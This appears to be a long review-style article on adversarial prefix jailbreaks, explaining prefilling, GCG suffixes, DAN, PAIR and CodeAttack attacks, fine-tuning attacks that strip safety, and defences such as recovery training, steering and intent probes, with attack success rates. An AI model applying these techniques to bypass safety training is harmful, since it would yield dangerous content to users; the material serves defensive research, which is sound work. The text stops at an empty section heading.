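# Causal probing and intent-focused reinforcement training as defences against adversarial prefix jailbreaks

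## Adversarial prefixes and why safety training is shallow

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for harmful content, such as instructions for breaking into a house. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to give a harmful answer anyway. One of the simplest jailbreaks makes the answer begin with a few agreeable words, such as "Sure, here is", which are called an adversarial prefix. The model will often continue from the prefix and comply with a request that it would otherwise have refused. The prefix is harmless in itself and does not change the request, so a model whose refusal depended on the intent of the request (what it asks for, whatever wording surrounds it) should still refuse.

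Several groups have tried to make refusal depend more on the intent behind a request. In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) proposed TSC-GRPO, which trains a small network to detect intent from the model's internal states, then uses its output as a reward in reinforcement learning. Such defences are based on a particular explanation of why the prefix works, which starts with how a language model generates text.

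### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request $x$ and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Nothing in this formula depends on who wrote $y_{<t}$. If somebody else supplied the first five tokens, the model conditions on them just as if it had picked them itself. And in ordinary writing, a sentence that promises a list of steps nearly always goes on to give the steps. So an agreeable opening makes a compliant sixth token more likely, the sixth makes a compliant seventh more likely, and so on down the page. The same pull works the other way: an answer that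 opens with an apology usually goes on to decline.

To make each prediction, the model computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier or mapping that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the vector's entries, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the final-layer hidden state at the end of each request. They claim that the signal the probe detects fades once a compliant opening is in place, and call this semantic representation decay. A successful probe is evidence that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

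### Prefilling and three things people confuse with it

Prefilling means writing the first tokens of the model's answer for it. It involves no persuasion, because the tokens are there whether or not the model would have generated them.

Asking the model to begin its answer a certain way is different, because the instruction is in the user's message and the model can ignore it. The attempt fails if the model refuses from the first token. Wrapping a harmful request in harmless text, such as a story or a role to play, changes how the request reads but may not affect the opening of the answer, so a defence that only checks openings can miss it.

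An optimised suffix, a string that a search algorithm finds and appends to the request, is closely related to prefilling. The best-known algorithm, GCG, uses the model's own gradients to guide the search. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that such searches usually target the probability that the model will open with an affirmative phrase, so that the model writes the adversarial prefix itself. This is an easier target than the harmful answer.

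Prefilling requires control over the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) has full control, and a 2026 survey tested how well the attack works across such models. For a model behind a paid interface, the provider decides whether to allow prefilling. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to offer it as an ordinary feature. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role play, although Anthropic did not support it with extended thinking.

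Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support prefilling on any cloud, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, an April 2026 release note from Agno, which makes software for AI agents. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that these newer models also return an error when a request includes a prefilled answer, as Claude Fable 5 did, and advises developers to put their instructions in the system prompt instead. Some hosts also block prefilling themselves. A Databricks employee, replying to a user named cormierjohn on the company's forum, confirmed that its endpoint for Anthropic's models rejects such requests before they reach Claude. But a provider's ban covers only its own models, and no provider can enforce one on weights that people run themselves.

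### How deep the refusal goes

Two measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge, usually another language model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that jailbreak success also depends on the threat model, the number of attempts and the defence setting, so ASRs are much less comparable across experiments than within one. The second measure is over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It needs to be measured alongside ASR because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero.

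Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, just enough to start a refusal. They first noted that refusals tend to open with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

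A short refusal prefix can sharply reduce harmful answers even from base models, which have gone through pre-training but no safety training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the benchmark's instructions and the Gemma-7B base model to 85.4%. When their answers were prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. On this benchmark, those five words make a model with no safety training look about as safe as its aligned counterpart.

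This opens a cheap route for safety training: raise the probability of a refusal opening and leave everything after it alone. To see whether real models had taken that route, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models position by position:

$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The answers $y$ were harmful ones from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so $D_k$ measures how differently the two models would continue after the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the later ones, which means that well into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts much as its base model does.

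They argue that the usual training procedure rarely teaches a model to stop complying partway through an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, who do not naturally start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what it would write after one.

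Qi and colleagues prefilled the first $k$ tokens of harmful answers and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect comes from the first five tokens. However, the prefilled text was the start of an actual harmful answer, which gives the model more information than a bare "Sure, here is".

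### Two remedies, one of which leaves the alignment shallow

Qi and colleagues use an extreme case to show what has to change. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token, $\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$. Training can push the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The product is then 0 and the model looks perfectly safe, but if someone supplies $h_1$, the model completes the harmful answer with probability 1.

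Their first remedy addresses the second factor. They built 256 training examples, each with a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to produce $r$ after seeing $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of $h$. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal; otherwise they drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. When $k$ is above 0, the text switches abruptly from a harmful answer to a refusal. Ordinary training data lack such text because human annotators and the model are both unlikely to write it. To preserve general ability, they also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers.

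The training sharply reduced the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat, to 2.8%, 2.9%, 3.4% and 4.5% with 5, 10, 20 and 40 prefilled tokens. Divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as the diagnosis predicts. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The prefilling tests stayed within the range covered by training, which used the same kind of prefix at lengths up to 100 tokens. The GCG results are a better test of generalisation, because the recovery examples contain no optimised suffixes. Under GCG, the ASR fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another benchmark, AdvBench. The training therefore helped against an attack it had not covered, but that attack still succeeded on nearly one request in five.

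The other remedy addresses fine-tuning attacks, in which someone undoes a model's safety by training it a little further. Shallowness makes this easy. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs and saw the ASR go from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, with the largest changes in the first few token positions. So they wrote a fine-tuning objective that makes those positions stiff:

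$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the aligned model at position $t$. The gradient for each token is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient times a weight. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model's probability for that token rises above the aligned model's, faster where $\beta_t$ is larger. $\beta_t$ is set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for each of the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

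With this objective, the same kind of attack reached an ASR of 4.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning remained mostly effective, but on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under standard fine-tuning. The objective does not defend against prefilling. It leaves safety concentrated in the first few tokens and protects those tokens during fine-tuning. This protection works only if the provider chooses the training objective, because anyone with the weights on their own machine can use a different one.

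### Why the gradients gather at the start

Safety training data contain whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, so it is a little odd that training on them changes the model's predictions for so few of those tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken.

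Their assumption is a strong form of this tendency. For every answer in the safety data, refusals and harmful answers alike, the base model eventually becomes nearly certain of each next token. For any small $\epsilon$, that is, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Near-certainty matters because of the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. When one token already has almost all of the probability, small changes in the scores hardly move it. From this they derive a bound on how strongly the late predictions respond to a change in the parameters $\theta$:

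$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\big\|_F< C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad\text{for } t>t_c$$

The constant $C$ limits how fast the raw scores can change, and $y_{:t}$ is the answer up to position $t$. For example, training has almost no effect at the fortieth token of a refusal, because the base model would have written that token anyway, given the first thirty-nine.

The theorem extends this from a single update to a whole training run of supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Training starts from the base model and takes a fixed number of gradient steps. If the gradients and curvature stay bounded and the steps are small enough, each step only slightly weakens the near-certainty at late positions, so the late gradients stay small at the next step too. At the end of training, the late predictions are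 within a chosen tolerance of the base model's, so the alignment is shallow.

The intuition seems right, but the theorem supports it less firmly than one might hope. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the next token of refusals and harmful answers. The probabilities climbed steeply after the first positions and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues argue that exact-token probabilities of around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, and they describe the result as support for a soft version of the assumption. But with $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound becomes $C$, which holds for any model without any assumption. An average of 0.5 presumably mixes near-certain tokens with less predictable ones, so some of the suppression may survive, but the formula does not establish how much.

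The theorem also relies heavily on its step-size condition, which caps the number of steps times the step size times the largest gradient, and hence the total distance the parameters can travel. It therefore covers gentle training and does not establish what happens under longer or harder training. Ulurmak and Kurban class mechanistic accounts of this general kind as hypotheses tied to particular models and interventions.

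If models simply continue the text before them, a harmful passage should lead to more harmful text wherever it appears, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a short harmful span at a random point inside a refusal and letting the model continue. The ASR exceeded 75% for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. This adds little to the threat in the ordinary case, because anyone who can write into the middle of an answer can also write its opening. The result is more useful as a diagnosis, since it shows that a refusal already under way offers very little protection against what comes next.

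For each training example, they therefore take a refusal, try inserting a harmful span at 32 random positions, and keep the position where the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text rather than restart a refusal. They then train the model to refuse from there. They compared this method with further training on ordinary refusals and with a version of the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. Both their method and the Qi version used harmful spans of 50 tokens. The figures are ASRs for Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI.

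| What the model practised | Span inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Span inside a refusal, 100 tokens | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusing after the worst-placed span | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening only partly protects it against harmful text that appears later in a response. Training with the harmful span in the worst position removes most of the remaining weakness. However, this second method defends against prefilling no better than the first on this model, and it did worse on Gemma-2-9b-it at every length tested (29.2% against 22.6% at 100 tokens). Both hardened models also weaken as the prefilled text grows beyond the 50 tokens used in training, so the depth of their protection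 seems to depend a good deal on the length of the training examples.

The new training did lower the ASR of GCG from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark. But that comparison was with the original model, so it is unclear how much the worst-placed spans contributed, or whether any extra refusal training would have worked as well.

### Whether shallowness depends on the training method

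If ordinary training tends towards shallow refusals, a different method might avoid them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods, applying each to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The methods were plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that, like DPO, trains on pairs of answers.

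ORPO gave the lowest ASR on 2,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. Llama's ASR was 47.8% after plain fine-tuning, 45.3% with reasoning and 21.8% with ORPO. For Gemma the figures were 44.2%, 38.6% and 3.4%. However, Gemma trained with ORPO also refused 31.6% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 0.8% with reasoning. Part of ORPO's advantage may come from its data, because it needs paired answers and so trained on a different set of prompts.

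The measured over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the judge. For Gemma after plain fine-tuning, a search for refusal phrases put over-refusal at 36.0%. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, put it at 0.0% because needless refusals are safe text.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the parts of each network that carry the refusal, by swapping internal activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measuring the change in the output. In Llama, plain fine-tuning left a single attention head with the dominant effect, and that head worked against refusal, while ORPO spread the effect over many components. In Gemma, the effect was spread out under both methods, so the pattern depends on the architecture as well as the training method. These results show how widely refusal is spread across the network, which is separate from how far it lasts into the answer. A refusal could draw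 on every component and still control only the first five tokens. Their two attack collections don't directly test how long refusal lasts, because they alter the user's prompt and leave the model to write the opening of its answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides more direct evidence on token depth. It compared standard DPO with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers at each position up to 128. Summed over the whole answer, the staged version suppressed them about three times as much on all three models tested. Between positions 20 and 100, where shallow alignment should have faded, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged models also resisted prefilling better, which the paper attributes to the added depth, although the staging may have changed other things as well.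 DPO is one of the two objectives in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, so choosing it does not by itself determine how deep the refusal will go.

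## Whether the model loses track of the harmful request

Shallow alignment describes how a model behaves after an adversarial prefix, but not what happens inside it. The hidden states may stop carrying the fact that the request was harmful, leaving nothing to trigger a refusal. Or they may still carry it, and the model continues anyway because safety training connected that information only to the first few tokens of an answer. Zhou and colleagues built TSC-GRPO on the first explanation, which they base on a single experiment.

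### The decay experiment

They ran 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, through Llama-2-7b-chat. At the end of each request, their linear probe on the final layer was right more than 98% of the time. Then they forced the answers to begin with "Sure, here is" and applied the same probe, without retraining it, to the tokens that followed the request. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. (The text of the paper puts it at chance, the caption of the graph slightly above.)

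Zhou and colleagues also plotted the hidden states using principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. Harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters before the prefix and a single cluster after it. They concluded that the compliant style of the prefix overwrites the intent, and that this semantic representation decay is the root cause of shallow alignment.

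### Why a failed probe doesn't show that the information is gone

A linear probe computes a score $w\cdot h+b$ from a hidden state $h$ and calls the request harmful if the score is positive. Suppose the prefix moves every hidden state by the same vector $d$, whatever the request was. The score becomes

$$w\cdot(h+d)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+w\cdot d$$

If $w\cdot d$ is a large negative number, the probe classifies every request as harmless. With 100 requests of each kind, its accuracy is exactly 50%. But the two groups are as far apart as before, so a new threshold would restore the original accuracy. The prefix must move the hidden states somehow, since the model is now partway through an answer instead of at the end of a question. So the probe could fail in this way whether or not the information was lost. The experiment doesn't include the obvious check, which is to train a new probe on hidden states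 from after the prefix. The plots don't settle the question either, because they keep only the largest sources of variation, which can hide a small but reliable difference.

The final layer is also an odd place to look for intent, because its output is used only to predict the next token and isn't available to later tokens. After "Sure, here", the next word is "is" whether or not the request is harmful, so the final-layer states should be similar. Before the prefix was added, Llama-2 was about to refuse most of the harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones, so the probe could have scored 98% by detecting the coming refusal rather than intent. If so, the experiment shows only that the model is no longer about to refuse once the prefix has forced it to comply.

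The word "overwritten" has a more basic problem. In models of this kind, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so appending "Sure, here is" does not change any hidden state of the request. Later tokens can still draw on those states through attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Information about the request's harmfulness can fail to reach later tokens, but other information about the request clearly does reach them, because the answer is about what the user asked for.

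The rest of the paper relies on information about the request's intent surviving the compliant prefix. Zhou and colleagues train a causal intent probe to give the same output for a request across different wordings and answer openings. The probe reads hidden states from a frozen model, including states from after a compliant prefix. In their theorem, they treat each hidden state as a mixture of intent and style, and conclude that the probe can recover the intent. No probe could do this if the prefix had removed the intent from the hidden state.

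They report no decoding accuracy for this later probe, so the probe doesn't prove that the information survives. A weaker version of their claim also remains possible, that the signal may persist in a form the rest of the network can't easily use. Testing that would require restoring the signal after the prefix and checking whether the model refuses again, which they did not do.

### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states, or removing it, and watching what happens to its behaviour:

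$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. Researchers usually obtain $v$ by averaging the hidden states for each of two contrasting groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

Steering can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. A probe may be able to read the length of a request from the hidden states, but that wouldn't mean the model refuses requests because of their length. Steering changes one thing inside the network while keeping the request fixed, so any difference in behaviour comes from that change. For example, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Arditi and colleagues on a refusal direction. Removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

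The evidence from steering is also limited, because strong steering can produce hidden states that no real prompt would produce. A direction that can change behaviour under steering may therefore not govern it in ordinary use.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two are distinct, although the refusal direction is often taken to represent harmfulness as well. They studied Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B and Qwen2-instruct-7B.

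A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the one at the last token of the template. Both can carry information about the whole request. But when the researchers deleted the closing template tokens, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This suggested that much of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

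To find out what each position encodes, they needed cases where the model's response didn't match the harmfulness of the request. They first computed the average hidden state of harmful requests that the model refused, and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the model's mistakes (harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused) were closer to. At the last token of the request, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful request was closer to the average for refused harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the mistakes grouped by outcome, so the same request was closer to the average for accepted harmless requests.

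Subtracting the averages at the last request token gives a harmfulness direction, and subtracting them at the last template token gives a refusal direction. On Llama2 the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet steering harmless requests along either direction can produce refusals. On Llama3, steering at the best layer gave refusal rates of 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect.

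Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the directions would have opposite effects. They appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. If a direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, the answer should flip to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to refuse, the answer should stay "No".

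Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, steering backwards along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but steering backwards along the refusal direction didn't. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request. It is weaker evidence that this judgement normally triggers a refusal, because the direction had much less effect on Llama2 and Qwen2.

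They then looked at three kinds of successful jailbreak: optimised suffixes from GCG, persuasive rewordings, and templates that wrap the request in a prepared scenario. They scored each prompt by whether its hidden states at the last request token were closer to the harmful average or the harmless one. They used that score as a detector of harmful prompts, so its accuracy on successful jailbreaks is also the share of them in which the harm signal survived:

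| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat-7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama3-instruct-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-instruct-7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

With suffixes, the harm signal was nearly always intact, but the model complied anyway. Results for persuasion were more mixed, and on Llama2 more than half of the successful prompts looked harmless by this measure. Models can also fail to detect harm without a jailbreak. Among plainly worded harmful requests that the models accepted, the signal was intact in 93.9% of cases for Llama2 but only 59.3% for Llama3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Models therefore sometimes fail to detect harm and sometimes detect it but comply anyway, in proportions that depend on the attack and the model.

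Fine-tuning provides clearer evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training examples, but the harmfulness score of those requests hardly changed.

### What happens once the answer has begun

Those measurements all stop at the end of the prompt, but semantic representation decay is a claim about the answer. Chua and colleagues extended the analysis to the answer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the directions from 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations.

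They examined successful prompts from three attack families. DAN asks the model to adopt a persona, PAIR uses a second model to keep rewording the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. On Llama, at the end of the prompt, the attacks had different signatures:

- DAN left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal.
- PAIR suppressed harmfulness, pushing it below the level of harmless prompts, while the refusal signal was active.
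- CodeAttack suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

PAIR is the surprising case because its prompts activated the refusal direction and the model still complied. A strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt is evidently not enough to produce a refusal. The signatures also vary by model. On Qwen, DAN and PAIR prompts showed moderate to high levels of both signals, but CodeAttack again looked harmless.

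Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the answer and computed new directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless answers. The refusal direction is the difference between refusals and the harmful answers the model gave after they removed its original refusal direction. The harm signal came back in the answers to DAN and PAIR prompts, which grouped with other harmful answers, even in the PAIR cases where the signal had been absent at the end of the prompt. It was weaker in CodeAttack answers. The refusal signal also came back for DAN and PAIR, and Chua and colleagues take this to mean that it arrived too late to change the answer. Their training method, HARC, is meant to link the two signals.

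This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose probe stayed near chance throughout the answer. The two studies used different models and attacks, and they also read the signal differently. Chua and colleagues fitted their directions to hidden states from the answer, while Zhou and colleagues reused a probe fitted at the end of the request. On Qwen, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction in the prompt and the one in the answer was 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. The two directions are related, but a probe fitted to one could easily fail on the other.

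However, a harm signal in the answer doesn't necessarily show that the model remembers the request. The new harmfulness direction is based on a comparison of harmful and harmless text, so it may detect only what the model is currently writing. A model that had completely lost track of the request would still have different hidden states while writing about burglary than while writing about baking. This may not matter for a defence, since either kind of signal could trigger a late-stage refusal, but it matters a great deal for diagnosing whether the model loses track of the request. Right after "Sure, here is", the answer contains no harmful text yet, so a harm signal there could come only from the request.

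### Prefilling is a different case

The attacks that Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues analysed all change the prompt, so they can change the hidden states at the end of it. None of them involves prefilling. Prefilled tokens come after the prompt and can't affect those states, so even with a prefill, the harmfulness and refusal signals at the end of a harmful request are exactly what they would be if the model were about to refuse. Prefilling skips the point at which the model would have acted on these signals, so whatever goes wrong must go wrong at the tokens of the answer.

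*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested prefilling directly, including with long passages of harmful text. It compared probes at the last token the model had generated with probes at a fresh copy of the assistant header (the template tokens that normally open the model's turn) inserted partway through the answer. Probes at the inserted header detected harm more accurately at every layer and in all the model families tested. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, header tokens also worked better than generic tokens such as a line break.

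So a signal that is faint at the latest token can be much clearer one step later, if the next token is one where the model's response is normally determined. Because the header is the same for every request, the information must have come from earlier hidden states. This counts against the idea that a compliant opening erases the signal. But with long harmful prefills, the header probes may be detecting harmful text in the answer instead of the intent of the request, so the result doesn't show whether the signal survives a short, harmless-looking prefix.

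Shallow alignment, as Qi and colleagues describe it, could occur even if the model registers the harm throughout. They add that random sampling can sometimes get past the refusal in the same way, because with suitable settings the model may happen to pick a different opening and then continue from it.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their answer, so a refusal signal has much longer to fade. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model will refuse and tracked its prediction through the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same value as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes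 the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are better aligned, showed little or no drop.

This probe has the same weakness as the one in the decay experiment, since Yin and colleagues trained it at one position and applied it at others. But they also intervened on the model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. They measured how much each head moved the probe's output towards or away from refusal at the point of the drop, and found a small number that moved it strongly away. Switching off 3% of heads brought the ASR below 10%, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge. Before the intervention, the two distilled models had ASRs of 31.2% and 32.0% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

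The result suggests that these models could refuse and that particular components suppressed the refusal. It is weaker evidence about whether the models recognised the request as harmful, because the probe predicts refusal rather than harmfulness. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that switching off heads can damage unrelated abilities, and that other parts of a network may compensate for a missing head.

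In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the start of the reasoning in two of the same distilled models (R1-7B and R1-8B) and a larger one. They derived refusal directions from ordinary chat models of the same families and measured how strongly the reasoning models' hidden states aligned with them. Both kinds of model had fairly similar refusal signals while processing a harmful prompt, but at the first generated token the chat models kept a strong signal and the reasoning models lost it. The reasoning models nearly always began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse, so in effect they generate their own mild adversarial prefix.

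Yang and colleagues then restored the signal by adding the refusal direction at the first generated token only. A small network set the strength by predicting how far the reasoning model's signal had fallen below that of its chat counterpart. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, this cut the ASR from 49.20% to 15.02% for R1-7B and from 37.38% to 7.35% for R1-8B. This is the closest thing in this literature to the intervention missing from the decay experiment, although it restores refusal, not harmfulness, and follows an opening the model would have chosen itself.

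Three results complicate the explanation based on the drop. Forcing the word "Safety" as the first token worked about as well, with ASRs of 20.13% and 4.47%, so the benefit isn't specific to the refusal direction. R1-8B also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts. Finally, a larger drop doesn't mean a less safe model. Relative to the chat models, the drop averaged 189% for R1-8B and only 20% for R1-7B on the paper's normalised scale, yet it was easier to get harmful answers from R1-7B.

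Yang and colleagues' most informative result on whether information is lost may come from a defence called SafeToken. They froze the whole model and trained one new token embedding, the vector that represents a token at the model's input, to sit at the start of the reasoning. On StrongREJECT, the ASR fell to 4.8% for R1-7B and 2.2% for R1-8B. Putting the same kind of token at the front of the prompt instead gave ASRs of 64.9% and 41.9%, which is worse than using no token.

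SafeToken is a single fixed vector, so it can't contain a judgement about each request. To refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, the model has to rely on distinctions already encoded in its frozen weights. R1-8B did this fairly well, with over-refusal on XSTest, a set of prompts that test for needless refusals, rising from 5.2% to 11.6%. On R1-7B, over-refusal rose from 13.2% to 37.2%, so part of that model's improvement was indiscriminate caution. SafeToken also helped less against GCG suffixes, which still succeeded 25.3% of the time on R1-8B. Yang and colleagues suggest that some jailbreaks interfere with the model's recognition of harm, and a token that encourages the model to act on that recognition can't help when the recognition is missing.

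### An experiment that would decide the question

Most of this evidence suggests that the model has a signal that the request is harmful but doesn't use it, at least when the attack leaves the request in plain words. But none of these studies combined a short prefilled opening, a probe for the harmfulness of the request, and an intervention on that signal. An experiment that did all three would take fairly little compute on an open-weight model.

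Testing whether the model loses track of the harmful request would require pairs of requests that differ only in the words that make one of them harmful. Yang and colleagues made such pairs for another purpose, for example by changing a request to teach children to use firearms into one about tools. Every answer would begin with the same few harmless words, so that any harm signal could come only from the request. New probes, trained at each layer and each position after the prefix, would then show whether the signal is still there. They would have to be tested on requests and prefixes that were not in their training data.

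The next step would be to steer the tokens of the answer, once along a harmfulness direction fitted at those positions and once along a refusal direction. A random direction of the same length would show whether any disturbance has the same effect, and the harmless requests would show whether the model had simply begun to refuse everything. The main outcomes would be:

| New probes after the prefix | Adding the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction | What it would mean |
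|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at every layer | Refusals return | Refusals return | The signal is lost, but the model would still act on it |
| Succeed | Little effect | Refusals return | The signal is present and unused |
| Succeed, but less clearly than before the prefix | Refusals return | Refusals return | The signal is present but too weak |

If the signal of harmful intent is lost or too weak, keeping it constant throughout the answer, as in intent pinning, should be enough to restore refusals. If the signal is present but unused, strengthening it would achieve little, and training would have to connect it to refusal at later tokens. TSC-GRPO could work in either case, because it also rewards the model for switching to a refusal after a bad start. A fall in its attack success rate (ASR) therefore wouldn't show that the diagnosis behind it was right.

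## A probe trained to read intent whatever the wording

Zhou and colleagues want to keep the signal of harmful intent steady throughout an answer, so they first need a way to measure it. The first stage of TSC-GRPO trains the causal intent probe, a small neural network that turns each hidden state into a vector with few dimensions and a length of 1. Ideally, a given request produces the same vector at every point in the answer.

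They treat each hidden state as a mixture:

$$h=f(c,s)$$

The content $c$ is the user's intent, and the style $s$ is the context around it, including the prompt template and any opening of the answer. Only $h$ is observable, so the probe has to recover $c$ from it. The paper compares $h$ to a cocktail, $c$ to the alcohol and $s$ to the juice and ice. An ordinary harm classifier isn't specifically trained to isolate intent. It will use any feature that separates harmful from harmless requests in its training data, including an agreeable opening if that mostly accompanies harmless requests.

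### What the probe trains on

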